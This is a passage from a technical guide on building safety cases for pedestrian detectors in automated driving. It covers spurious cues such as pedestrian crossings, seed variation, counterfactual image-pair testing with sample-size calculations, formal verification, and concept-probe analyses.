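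The copies of the model averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Scores on the ordinary images barely predicted which copies would do better on the altered ones.

The standard deviation was much smaller, at 0.2 points, on ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing objects in unusual settings and positions. ObjectNet is a closer match for missing context than pixelation is, so these results do not suggest that the choice of seed alone would make one detector dependent on crossings and another free of them. However, two detectors could differ in this way and still have similar average scores. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ordinary images of the same kinds of object.

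D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect in ten models that graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The models differed only in how the last stage of training began, and their scores varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test.

Later work has extended these findings, including to driving. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained 116 graph networks to predict what a car would do from the objects around it, and kept the 32 whose performance came within 5% of the best. They then ranked the input features by their estimated influence on each model's predictions. Agreement between the networks' rankings averaged 0.07, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement. For a hundred simpler tree-based models, it averaged 0.32. Some of this disagreement may be harmless,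 because two features that carry the same information can trade places in a ranking. Spieker and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data which differences reflect equally good reasons and which reflect spurious ones.

Outside driving, *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B* (2026) reports on three training runs of a model that answers questions about music videos. The runs ended with nearly identical training loss, the quantity that training minimises, but their accuracies differed by up to 7.5 points, and the run with the lowest loss had the lowest accuracy. On comparison questions, one run scored about 76% and another 100%.

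*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) reports published standard deviations between seeds in medical imaging, ranging from 0.2 to 2.4 points. In the paper's simulations, with a standard deviation of one point, a model had to lead by more than three points before one could be confident that it was better. The underlying studies used only a few hundred cases each. Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation overall in larger test sets, but say it may remain substantial within subgroups.

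In a safety case, the data argument is about a dataset, but the claim is about one set of weights. If the team retrains the detector on the same data, the data argument is unchanged, but earlier evidence that the detector works away from crossings no longer applies. A useful check is to train several copies on the same data and compare their recall away from crossings. If recall differs by more than chance would explain, the data do not determine how the model treats the cue.

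### Cues inherited from a pretrained backbone

The argument so far assumes that the model has learned only from the team's own data, which is rarely true. Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained backbone on their own images. The backbone is the part of a network that turns an image into features, and its weights were learned from a much larger collection. Hawkins's road-sign team, for example, reused a truck detector.

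Girrbach and colleagues measured how associations in such a collection carry over to models. They labelled nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M and counted how often each gender appeared with particular categories in the captions. A straight-line fit to these counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in two kinds of model trained on the collection: CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a phrase, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images. The study does not cover street scenes, and such a fit does not prove cause. Still, a model that can learn to link "man" with "criminal" in this way could probably also learn to link "pedestrian" with "crossing".

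A developer can seldom repeat the exercise. LAION distributes web addresses instead of images, and by September 2022 the team could recover only about 90% of the collection. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 models fine-tuned from a single backbone, which Google had pretrained on JFT-300M, its internal collection of 300 million images. An outside developer given those weights could not have counted anything in those images. The 30 models varied more on altered images than on ordinary ones, so sharing a backbone did not make them behave alike.

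Pretraining can also help. In the blond-hair experiment, pretraining on ImageNet raised accuracy in the worst group from 67% to 73%. Perceived gender remained about as easy to recover from the network's features as before, with a score of 0.74 compared with 0.71 (0.5 is chance). Fine-tuning on balanced data had therefore not erased this information, although the network may not have used it to judge hair colour.

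The safety case should at least name the backbone and its training data, and state what the team knows about them. If the team knows nothing about them, the data argument covers only the fine-tuning data.

### Searching for associations nobody listed

Every count described so far requires a list of cues. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 search for associations without such a list. Most of them use vision-language models, which learn from images and text together.

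*ConceptScope* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2025) searches the training data for possible spurious cues. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks CLIP's internal activations down into thousands of separate features, many of which correspond to something a person can name. To decide whether a feature is part of the object, it hides either the matching region of the image or everything else, and measures how well CLIP still recognises the class. It then flags features that are not part of the object but are unusually strong in images of that class. In ImageNet, for instance, about 75% of the leatherback turtles are on beaches and 15% are under water.

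They tested the method on datasets with known cues, checking how many of the top ten images retrieved for a suspected cue contained it. The figure was 100% for CelebA and for Waterbirds, a benchmark that links types of bird to land or water backgrounds. On NICO++, which has more varied scenes, it was 73–74%, compared with 60–67% for the best earlier method. In a separate test of recognising labelled properties, the features had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.72. Two methods based on automatic captions scored 0.58 and 0.43, partly because captions often use generic words.

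The method can find an imbalance in the training data even if the test images include no pedestrians away from crossings. A search that starts from the model's mistakes would miss it, because the model would never be tested on such pedestrians. However, the method compares a feature's strength with that of other features in the same class. In driving data, "road" would be strong for almost every class, so a team would have to compare frames with and without pedestrians to see which features matter.

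*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) searches a pretrained model instead, which suits a backbone whose training data nobody can inspect. The method takes a set of images and a query such as "person", and uses the model to find the images that match best. A second model captions all the images, and a language model extracts the things mentioned in the captions. The method then reports anything significantly more or less common among the best matches than in the whole set.

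In one collection of faces, this search showed that a model ranked smiling people and Asian people higher as matches for "person". The researchers repeated the search on another collection, and 14 of 15 associations had the same direction. Some were much weaker, such as one for shirts, which fell from 6.1 percentage points to 0.4.

Parent and colleagues prove that an imperfect captioner still gives the right direction on average if it detects a thing better than chance. They assume that the captioner's error rates are the same among the best matches as elsewhere. A captioner that mentions crossings more often when people are on them would break that assumption, as in the labelling example above.

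Two related methods offer less evidence. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) generates synthetic images that exaggerate a dataset's typical patterns and counts the words in their captions. For Waterbirds, the most frequent words describe the environment, which is the known cue. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) searched 11 image datasets and reports that in most, over half the images contain at least one spurious attribute. That figure does not measure how often these attributes cause a model to make mistakes.

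Any of these searches would have a good chance of finding the crossing in the first table, since it appears in 80% of frames with pedestrians and 10% of those without. They are less likely to find these:

- Joint cues: ConceptScope and SPELUNKA examine features or words one at a time, so the day-and-night pattern would not stand out.
- Rendering artefacts: captions seldom mention a faint edge around a figure, and ConceptScope can find only what CLIP's activations represent.
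- Small objects: ConceptScope locates features on a coarse grid and does less well on small things, such as a distant bollard.
- Rare things: SPELUNKA drops anything that its captions mention fewer than ten times.

The published tests use portraits, birds, household scenes and similar photographs, so a team would first have to measure the miss rate on its own footage. It could do this by planting a few artificial cues in a copy of the data and counting how many the search finds. The team could get ideas for these cues from *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), which assembles 124 spurious correlations from real image datasets to test large vision-language models.

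### What a data argument does establish

Burton treats limitations in the training data as one cause of a model's insufficiencies, alongside causes such as the model's architecture. On this view, a data argument is evidence that the team has reduced one cause. With invented figures, the claim could read:

"In each dataset, by day and by night separately, the share of frames with a crossing SHALL differ by no more than two percentage points between frames with pedestrians and frames without."

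An assessor can verify this by counting, though errors in the labels can make the counts wrong. If it holds, no rule based only on crossings and time of day can do much better than guessing from the time of day alone. Training on the data rewards the use of crossings less than training on the original 20,000 frames does, and the experiments with coloured digits suggest that the difference can be large.

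The data also let the team make the decisive measurement, which is the detector's recall on pedestrians away from crossings. If the verification data contain 2,000 such pedestrians and the frames are independent, the team can estimate a recall of 95% to within about one percentage point. Twenty pedestrians would be too few for that precision. The data alone do not show whether the trained detector reaches 95%, so the team has to test it.

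## What can counterfactual tests show, and how many are enough?

In a counterfactual test, a team changes one suspected cue in an image, such as a pedestrian crossing, leaves the pedestrian unchanged, and checks whether the detector still finds the pedestrian. If the two images differ only in the crossing, a change in the result must come from the crossing. The reliability of the result therefore depends on how well the edit isolates the cue. The test also needs far more image pairs than one might expect.

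### From a suspected cue to a count

For the crossing, the procedure could be:

1. Take the cue from the cue list and define the change, such as replacing the crossing with the road surface around it.
2. Draw pedestrians at random from those the safety requirement covers, for example people on the vehicle's path who are within 40 metres and at least half visible.
3. Make the second image of each pair, and discard faulty pairs before anyone sees the detector's results.
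4. Run the detector on both images with the same settings, including the confidence threshold.
5. Match the detected boxes to the pedestrian by label and overlap.
6. Count the pedestrians found in both images, in only one, and in neither.

Invented results for 2,000 pairs might look like this:

| | Found without crossing | Missed without crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Found with crossing | 1,920 | 50 |
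| Missed with crossing | 10 | 20 |

Recall is 98.5% with the crossing and 96.5% without it, both above the 95% required in the earlier example. But the detector lost 50 of the 2,000 people (2.5%) when the crossing was removed, and the supporting requirement allowed 1%.

The 50 losses are harmful. The 10 gains endanger nobody, although they show that the crossing sometimes makes a person harder to detect. A change in a box's position matters only if it exceeds what the position requirement allows. If the confidence score drops from 0.9 to 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the model still detects the person, but the team should record the drop because the same person might fall below the threshold in worse light.

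The tests also need pairs without a pedestrian, to find false detections that could make the car brake. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a set of paired driving scenarios in a simulator, includes one in which a picture of a walking child appears on an advertisement or bus stop. The matching scenario has no picture, and the car should drive the same way in both.

A later frame can make up for a miss, so the team also needs paired video of whole approaches. Editing each frame separately can make the replaced road surface flicker. *AutoMT* (2025), a tool for testing driving systems, avoids this by editing one image and passing it to a video model trained on driving data, which generates the rest of the sequence. The video model also generates the pedestrian, so the team has to check that the person has not changed.

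### Four ways to make a pair

| Method | Main advantage | What may change besides the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Staged recording, such as covering a crossing with road-coloured matting | Real camera, person and light | Pose, clouds and passing traffic |
| Simulation | Exact repetition of everything else | Nothing within the pair, but both images are artificial |
| Cut-and-paste | Real pixels for the person | Edges, shadows, lighting, scale and the rest of the background |
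| Generative editing | Realistic changes to part of a real image | Details of the person or other road users, and traces of the generator |

Staged recording is the most convincing method but would be expensive beyond a few hundred pairs. Simulation is cheap, but a simulator can contain spurious cues of its own. *Fail2Drive* notes that in version 2 of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, pedestrians appear only when they matter to the scenario. A model trained there may learn to react strongly to any pedestrian, even one in a crowd on the pavement.

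Generative editing has become a practical compromise. *SparseWAM* (2026), a paper on driving models, edited real driving frames to remove the vehicle ahead, insert a pedestrian, or change the scene to night or rain, with 400 pairs of each kind. Because such edits can fail without warning, two people checked every image to confirm that the edit was complete, looked real, and left the road, other road users and viewpoint unchanged. They rejected 1.82% of the initial edits.

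Other tests have found much higher failure rates. In *TrafficImag* (2026), a benchmark of edited roadside scenes, GPT Image 2 failed in 10.0% of attempts to remove a vehicle and 23.3% of attempts to insert one. An inserted vehicle must have the right lane, heading, size, lighting and contact with the ground, whereas removal mostly requires filling a gap. Removing a crossing is therefore probably easier than adding one under a pedestrian's feet.

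Even rare editing flaws matter when the permitted loss rate is low. If one pair in 200 has an unnoticed flaw that makes the detector miss the person, a detector that ignores crossings will still show about 15 losses in 3,000 pairs. Software can check for some of these flaws. The method in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) accepts an edit only if the image changes enough inside the target area and very little outside it. This would catch an altered pedestrian, but not an unrealistic patch of road where the crossing used to be.

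Discarding faulty pairs can also bias the test. If edits fail most often in dark or crowded scenes, the remaining pairs will be easier than the scenes the model faces across the ODD. The team should therefore report how many pairs it rejected in each condition.

### Control edits

A control edit puts an image through the same processing without changing the cue. If the detector's result changes anyway, the processing is at least partly responsible.

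In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) used a control to test whether cut-and-paste editing alone affects image classifiers, which name the object in an image but do not locate it. Li cut 800 objects, including cars, buses and trucks, out of photographs and pasted each one back onto its own background. A classifier failed if its number of correct answers changed by more than eight. Of 20 classifiers, 18 passed on one set of photographs and 14 on another, so the editing alone disturbed six on the second set.

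This control measures only the net change, so a classifier that lost 40 objects and gained 40 others would pass. A team that cares about losses should count them separately. The control also hides bad cutting, because a rim of bright sky left around a cut-out pedestrian blends into the same sky but shows against a dark wall.

A stricter control moves the pedestrian from one crossing to another. The team then compares those results with the ones on plain road. Both sets of images contain the same kind of seam. ImageNet-9, an older benchmark that Li describes, used this idea by taking some replacement backgrounds from images of the same class and others from images of a random class.

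A team can check generative edits by removing an object and putting it back. *MObI* (2025) did this in driving scenes, and a standard detector that combines camera and lidar located the reinserted objects with only small errors. The detector's boxes for untouched objects stayed almost identical. Such objects can serve as a control in any edited street scene, with no extra editing.

Tests that change the lighting need a different comparison, because they cut nothing out of the image. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) matched synthetic low-light pedestrians with real ones of similar size and brightness. With a realistic model of camera noise, a person detector's scores on the two were statistically indistinguishable, except under a strict standard for box overlap. The paper suggests that less accurate labels on the real dark images could explain the exception.

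In the invented example, the team could repaint an equally large patch of ordinary road in each of the 2,000 images. Suppose the detector then loses 12 people. Subtracting them from the 50 would lower the estimated effect of the crossing from 2.5% to 1.9%. The subtraction is valid only if repainting a crossing does no more damage than repainting plain road, so a cautious safety case would count all 50.

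An edit can also hide a detector's reliance on crossings, for instance by leaving faint stripes that the detector still picks up. To check for this, the team could train a second detector on images in which every pedestrian stands on a crossing, and run the same test on it. If the test doesn't reveal the second detector's reliance on crossings, a clean result for the original detector is only weak evidence that it doesn't rely on them.

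### What the experiments have found

The most direct evidence on road users comes from *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling* (Son, Almutairi and Kusari, 2025), a follow-up to the Cityscapes experiments described at the start. The paper tested ALDI++, a detector trained to adapt to new conditions such as fog. Over five repetitions of the cut-and-paste test, mean average precision fell from 70.1 to an average of 50.7 points, with a standard deviation of about one point. The detector still depended on the background even after adapting to new weather.

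The loss was larger in synthetic fog, where the score fell 29 points, from 67.6 to 38.4, compared with 19 points in clear images. Fog may make the detector depend more on context, which would be a reason to test cues under each weather condition. However, a foggy pedestrian on a clear photograph does not occur on real streets, so the unrealistic images may also explain some of the larger drop.

Son and colleagues also built a network that processes road users and background separately in one of its early layers. It did better, with its score falling from 73.6 to 59.8 points, but it needs an accurate outline of every road user as input. They took these outlines from the labels, which a car on the road would not have.

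In *ContextShift*, the 2026 benchmark of replaced backgrounds, Zlotnikov and colleagues checked whether detectors still proposed any box that overlapped the object, however low its confidence. On the backgrounds that matched the object least, the share of objects with such a box fell by 22.5%, while confidence in the remaining boxes fell by only 3.3%. Lowering the confidence threshold therefore recovered only part of the lost recall. A team that plans to compensate for missing context with a lower threshold should test whether the detector still proposes a box for the object.

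Zlotnikov and colleagues found the same trends when they blended the object into the background in other ways. In the fifth of unedited photographs where object and scene matched worst, the detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects per image than in the middle fifth. Replacing the backgrounds had raised misses by at least 90%, so pasted images seem to exaggerate the effect of a mismatch in ordinary photographs, although the baselines differ.

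*ReactBench-AD* (2026) gives a much more reassuring result. It inserts rendered pedestrians and cars into real driving scenes, changing only the pixels of the object and its shadow. Each object blocks the road at a point the vehicle would reach within two seconds. D-FINE-X, a standard detector, found the inserted objects in 99.3% of the front-camera images. When Zlotnikov and colleagues replaced the backgrounds in their test, a related model, D-FINE-L, missed two and a half times as many objects as it had with the original backgrounds. The two results are compatible because the objects inserted in *ReactBench-AD* were close, clearly visible and on a real road. The 99.3% figure does not separate people on crossings from people elsewhere, which is the comparison a safety case would need.

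Neighbouring objects can also be cues. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared photographs of objects with their usual companions and photographs of objects with unusual ones. Across five families of recognition models, scores were 5.4 to 11.0 points lower with unusual companions. The two groups contained different photographs rather than counterfactual pairs, so the photographs with unusual companions may have been harder in other ways.

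They also generated 5,523 artificial scenes, including combinations that never occur in the original photographs. Only 44.6% of the rendered scenes passed their checks for missing and unintended objects. Training on images with out-of-place objects pasted in narrowed the gap by up to 23.0 points on the generated scenes, but by at most 1.6 points on photographs. A team that measured the improvement only on generated images could greatly overestimate it.

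### How many pairs are enough

If the detector loses a share *p* of all pedestrians when the cue changes, the chance that *n* independent pairs show no loss is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The chance of seeing no losses in *n* pairs falls to 5% when the true loss rate *p* is about 3/*n*. A team that sees no losses can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about 3/*n*, which is 0.1% for 3,000 pairs.

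A test can also allow for a few losses, at the price of more pairs:

| Losses allowed | Pairs needed to show at most 1% | Pairs needed to show at most 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 470 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | about 770 | about 7,800 |

The extra pairs can be worthwhile, because a detector with a true loss rate of 0.05%, half the stricter limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 pairs without a loss. The team has to choose the number of pairs and permitted losses in advance. The 95% confidence level no longer holds if the team keeps adding pairs until the result passes, or repairs the detector and reruns the same pairs.

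Testing many cues raises the required number of pairs again. Suppose the team tests 50 cues, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a detector that is just over the limit. If the detector is just over the limit on all 50 and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one wrong pass is 92%. To keep the total risk at 5%, the team can allow each test a risk of 0.1%. The bound for a clean result on *n* pairs then becomes about 6.9/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9. With 3,000 pairs per cue, the team can claim a bound of only 0.23%. Reaching 0.1% takes about 6,900 pairs per cue, or about 345,000 in all.

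A team could run the 345,000 tests with only 6,900 independent pedestrians by editing each image 50 times, because dividing the risk in this way is valid even if the tests for different cues share images. This would be feasible with software, provided that someone can check the edits, but not with staged recordings.

With a smaller test, a developer could spread 3,000 pairs across all 50 cues and claim an average loss rate of 0.1%. That average could hide a serious problem, because a detector that lost 5% of people for one cue and none for the other 49 would have the same average.

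The team can use its pairs better by looking for difficult replacements first. Li used 20 of 40 classifiers to find the hardest combinations of object and background, such as trucks on the sea, and tested the other 20 on them. On the photographs used in the search, accuracy was 7.4 points lower than with random combinations, but after allowing for the search, Li judged this difference too uncertain to count. On new photographs, accuracy was 6.6 points lower (43.7% compared with 50.3%), which met Li's criterion. A team could use other models and development images to choose hard road surfaces, then test its own detector on new images.

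### Why frames from one drive are not independent

A camera that films a pedestrian for one second at 30 frames per second produces 30 nearly identical images, so a detector that loses the person in one edited frame will probably lose them in most of the others. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of frames by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of frames per person and *ρ* measures how similar the results for one person are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If 3,000 pairs come from 100 people and *ρ* is 0.9, the divisor is 27.1. The pairs are then worth about 111 independent ones, and the bound is 2.7% instead of 0.1%.

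A test without any losses gives the team no way to estimate *ρ*, so the safest approach is to count each pedestrian once, or each drive once if all the people on a drive share the same weather and streets. Li reused each photograph in eight images and therefore calculated uncertainty by resampling the photographs. The study *What Do They See?* (2026) used one frame from each of 700 nuScenes scenes, which last about 20 seconds each. With 700 pairs and no losses, a team could claim a loss rate of at most 0.43% for one cue, or about 1% for each of 50 cues. But the study chose the frame with the most objects in each scene, so a bound based on such frames would apply only to busy moments, not to the whole ODD.

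In an example from BMW's safety framework, Werling and colleagues also count encounters with pedestrians rather than frames. One of the three sensors misses no pedestrians in 1,000 representative encounters, and they estimate its failure probability as 1 in 1,002. This estimate is an average over the failure rates that fit the data. The 95% upper bound is about 3 in 1,000, so a safety case has to state which of the two figures it reports.

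The other two sensors miss one and two pedestrians, respectively. If the car brakes whenever at least two sensors detect someone, and the sensors fail independently, the probability that it fails to brake for a pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the whole system directly would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate. With this support, the camera detector would not need to show an extremely low loss rate on its own. However, the sensors might not fail independently if developers trained all their models on drives where nearly everyone used crossings.

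### What test coverage should mean

"We covered every cue" could mean that the team tested each cue once. Coverage can refer to at least four things:

- Cues: how many entries on the cue list the team tested.
- Values: which versions of each cue it tried, such as striped, brick-paved and signal-controlled crossings, and what it replaced them with.
- ODD conditions: whether it repeated the test at night, in rain and at different distances.
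- Combinations: whether it changed two cues together, or one cue in each condition.

The size of the measured effect can depend heavily on which values are tested. Li's classifiers recognised cars 9 percentage points less often against the sea than against a plain grey background, and 21 points less often against a concrete wall. A team that had tested only the sea would have found less than half of the larger drop.

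Testing every combination is unrealistic. With 50 cues, four replacements for each and 12 ODD conditions, there are 2,400 cells. Showing a loss rate of at most 1% in every cell, with a 5% risk of error shared across all cells, takes about 1,080 image pairs with no losses per cell, or 2.6 million in total. Reusing each image for every cue and replacement would reduce this to about 13,000 pedestrians, but the team would have to edit each image 200 times. Changing cues two at a time would add 1,225 pairs of cues to test.

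A safety case should therefore report the number of independent pairs, the losses and the resulting bound for each cue and replacement in each relevant condition. An invented extract for the crossing cue could look like this, with a separate 95% bound in each row:

| Replacement | Condition | Independent pairs | Losses | Loss rate at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | Day, dry | 1,500 | 0 | 0.2% |
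| Asphalt | Day, rain | 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Cobbles | Day, dry | 300 | 2 | 2.1% |
| Cobbles | Day, rain | 0 | none observed | no bound |

An assessor can see from this that the team has not shown a loss rate below 1% on cobbles and has no evidence for cobbles in the rain. A single figure such as "75% of cells covered" would hide the first problem. The team should first test the combinations that the hazard analysis connects to a collision, such as a missing crossing together with parked cars.

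### Formal verification as the limiting case

A test checks a finite number of changes. Formal verification uses mathematical reasoning to check every change in a defined set, which may be infinite. The DeepCert tool, which the AMLAS road-sign example uses for fog, shows how this works. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, model haze by mixing each pixel *x* with a haze colour *c*:

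*x*′ = (1 − *ε*)*x* + *εc*.

The image is unchanged at *ε* = 0 and a single solid colour at *ε* = 1. A solver receives this equation, a description of the network and an upper limit for *ε*. It searches for a haze level up to the limit at which another class scores at least as high as the correct one. If it proves that none exists, the network classifies the image correctly at every level in the range.

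The solver's results matched those of ordinary testing on all 30 speed-sign images used with two small networks. In a second case study, however, ordinary testing on one everyday photograph first found an error at a haze level of 0.365, while the solver found one at 0.072. The network recovered at higher haze levels before failing again, and the test had skipped over the first failure.

Such a proof covers only the image it starts from. By the same 3/*n* rule, even if 30 randomly chosen images all proved robust, up to about 10% of other images might not be. The two sign networks were only 82% and 85% accurate on clear images. The study's most accurate network reached 98.8%, but the formal results do not include it.

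A background swap can be written in a similar way. Let *m* be 1 for pixels on the pedestrian and 0 elsewhere, and let *b*₁ and *b*₂ be the old and new backgrounds:

*x*′ = *mx* + (1 − *m*)[(1 − *ε*)*b*₁ + *εb*₂].

A solver could produce a proof for this equation much as it does for haze, but the proof would be nearly useless. At intermediate values of *ε*, the image shows two streets superimposed, which no camera on the road will record. Only *ε* = 1 matters, and the team can check that case by running the detector once.

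Letting every background pixel vary freely would include all possible streets, but also meaningless noise and patterns that camouflage the person, so no detector could reasonably pass. A more promising approach is to describe backgrounds with a generative model, which turns a few numbers into an image, and verify the detector over a range of those numbers. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a generative model this way to verify driving controllers under changes in brightness and motion blur. For crossings, the generator would have to produce realistic streets without altering the pedestrian, and the proof would cover only the streets it can produce.

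Current tools are still far from doing this for a full-size detector. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Three of the sets of problems are close to the present question:

- In one, a generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance, with four further numbers controlling the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance, and the tool must prove that the estimate stays close to the chosen value. The images are at most 64 × 64 pixels, and each number varies only within a small range.
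- Another uses a version of the detector YOLOv2 with a much smaller backbone and images of 52 × 52 pixels. The tool must prove that at least one box still identifies the object after small changes to the pixels.
- A third moves the camera in an indoor scene, but only by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Son and colleagues ran their detectors on images of 1,024 × 2,048 pixels, about 775 times as many as the images in the YOLOv2 problems. Image size is one obstacle, and tools must also handle the steps that turn a network's raw output into final boxes. *VerifIoU* (2024) proved bounds on box overlap for a detector that looks for a single runway, but left the removal of duplicate boxes to future work.

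The tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 entrants in the 2026 competition returned at least one incorrect result or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. A safety case that cites a proof therefore needs evidence that the tool is reliable, or a proof that separate software can check. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want the competition to require such proofs.

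## What can concept analyses and attribution maps show?

A counterfactual test shows whether a detector's output changes with the crossing, but not how the detector computes that output. Concept analyses and attribution maps, techniques of the kind listed in the draft annex of ISO/PAS 8800, examine the model's internals, so they could provide evidence for the mechanism version of the claim (version C).

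### How to locate a concept in a network

A concept is a human-named property, such as "leg" or "crossing", that an analyst looks for in a model's internal activations. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a widely used method called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). For the crossing, it would work like this:

1. Collect images of crossings and random images without them. For one class, Kim and colleagues used only 30 images per concept.
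2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer, which gives a list of numbers for each image.
3. Train a linear classifier, or probe, to tell the two sets apart from these numbers. The concept activation vector *v* is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the crossing images.
4. For each image of a pedestrian, measure how the pedestrian score changes when the activations move slightly in the direction *v*.

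Let *a*(*x*) be the activations for image *x*, and let *h* be the rest of the network, which turns activations into a pedestrian score. The concept sensitivity is

*S*(*x*) = lim (*t* → 0) [*h*(*a*(*x*) + *tv*) − *h*(*a*(*x*))] / *t* = ∇*h*(*a*(*x*)) · *v*.

The TCAV score is the share of pedestrian images for which *S*(*x*) is positive. If a step towards "crossing" raises the pedestrian score in 930 of 1,000 images, the TCAV score is 0.93. A meaningless direction also produces a score, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the fit 500 times with different random images. They keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

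The method was designed for classifiers that label a whole image. A detector scores many candidate boxes, so a team must also choose which score *h* stands for. The natural choice is the score of the box that matches the pedestrian.

Kim and colleagues checked TCAV against a known answer by training four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written in the images. The captions were more reliable for some networks than for others. When tested on images without captions, all four networks still recognised cabs well, and the TCAV score for the cab itself was high. Networks trained on less reliable captions recognised cucumbers more accurately without captions, and their TCAV scores for the cucumber were also higher.

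An attribution map, also called a saliency map, gives each pixel of an image a number for its contribution to one output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as the pixel changes. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the actual image. SHAP estimates the average effect of switching a feature between its actual value and baseline values. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, point out that such maps show where a model focused but not what it focused on. A bright patch at a pedestrian's feet could come from the shoes, the stripes or the way the shoes interrupt the stripes. Kim and colleagues showed 50 people maps from the caption networks and asked how important the picture and the caption were. People got the order right only 52% of the time, when guessing would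 give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

### Encoded, sensitive and used

Nicolson and colleagues distinguish whether a network represents a concept from whether it uses the concept for its prediction. For a safety case, it helps to divide the second question again:

| Finding | Measurement | Meaning for the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| The network encodes the concept | Accuracy of a probe on new images | A linear rule can tell from the activations whether there is a crossing |
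| The output is sensitive to the concept | Concept sensitivity *S* | A tiny step along the crossing direction changes the pedestrian score |
| Removing the concept changes detections | Detections lost after the team removes the direction | The detector misses people it had found |

Finding that a detector encodes crossings doesn't imply that its pedestrian score depends on them. A detector that also labels road markings, for example, must encode crossings either way.

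Sensitivity to a concept also doesn't imply that the detector will miss pedestrians when the concept is absent. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of *S*, so a crossing that raised every pedestrian's score from 0.899 to 0.900 could give a TCAV score of 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would find every pedestrian with or without the crossing.

The opposite error, a low TCAV score for a detector that does rely on crossings, is more dangerous. Suppose the pedestrian score rises with an internal crossing signal *c* only until *c* reaches 1, so that the score is min(*c*, 1). If *c* is 3 for people on crossings, a small change in *c* does not affect the score, and both *S* and the TCAV score are zero. But removing the signal lowers the pedestrian score from 1 to 0, and the detector misses the person. A low TCAV score is therefore weak evidence that a detector does not rely on crossings.

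### What follows from a probe with 95% accuracy

Suppose a team trains a probe for "crossing", and it is right on 950 of 1,000 new frames, half of which show a crossing. According to Nicolson and colleagues, such classifiers typically reach 80–95%, so this is a good result. It follows that the layer contains information that goes with crossings and that a linear rule can extract. Several other conclusions do not follow:

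- The probe may not respond to the crossing itself. In the invented set of 20,000 frames from the discussion of data, a probe that responded only to pedestrians would be right about crossings 85% of the time. The team should check the probe on empty crossings and on people standing on plain road.
- The network may not have learned the concept. The photograph already contains the crossing, so even an untrained network may pass on enough information for a fairly accurate probe. The team can measure this by training a probe on a copy of the network with random weights.
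- The pedestrian score may not depend on the crossing at all, as with the detector that labels road markings.

The share of frames with crossings matters too. If only 5% of frames showed a crossing, a rule that always output "no crossing" would also be 95% accurate.

Poor accuracy from a linear probe also doesn't show that the model ignores a concept. For example, one activation in a layer might be high only when there is a crossing by day or no crossing at night, and another might be high only at night. If all four combinations of crossing or no crossing and day or night are equally common, no linear rule based on these activations can separate the frames with crossings from those without. Yet the two activations together determine whether there is a crossing, and later layers could use them.

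Nicolson and colleagues describe three further problems with concept vectors. A vector can be entangled with another concept, so its score includes the effect of both. It can also depend on location, which matters here because crossings usually appear in the lower half of a driving image. Finally, a vector in one layer generally has no exact equivalent in another, so results from a single layer may not describe the whole model. When they re-examined a published use of TCAV for skin cancer, entanglement made the explanations uninterpretable. The choice of negative examples also substantially changed what a vector represented. If a team used country roads as its images without crossings, its "crossing" vector might largely represent "town".

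### Why removing one direction may leave the information elsewhere

To remove a concept, a team can subtract the part of the activations that lies along its direction. If *v* has length 1, the new activations are

*a*′ = *a* − (*a* · *v*)*v*.

The original probe can no longer detect a crossing, but a new probe might. Suppose a crossing raises each of two activations by 3 units on average. Both also vary for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 2 in the second. The best linear probe gives the first activation four times the weight of the second because the first is less noisy. If the variations are independent and normally distributed, and half the frames show a crossing, this probe classifies 95% of frames correctly. After the team removes this probe's direction, a second probe trained on what remains still classifies 71% correctly.

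The team can repeat the removal until new probes do no better than chance. This removes linear information about the crossing from one layer, but non-linear information may survive. Many detectors also have connections that skip layers, so information about the crossing can bypass that layer and still reach the output.

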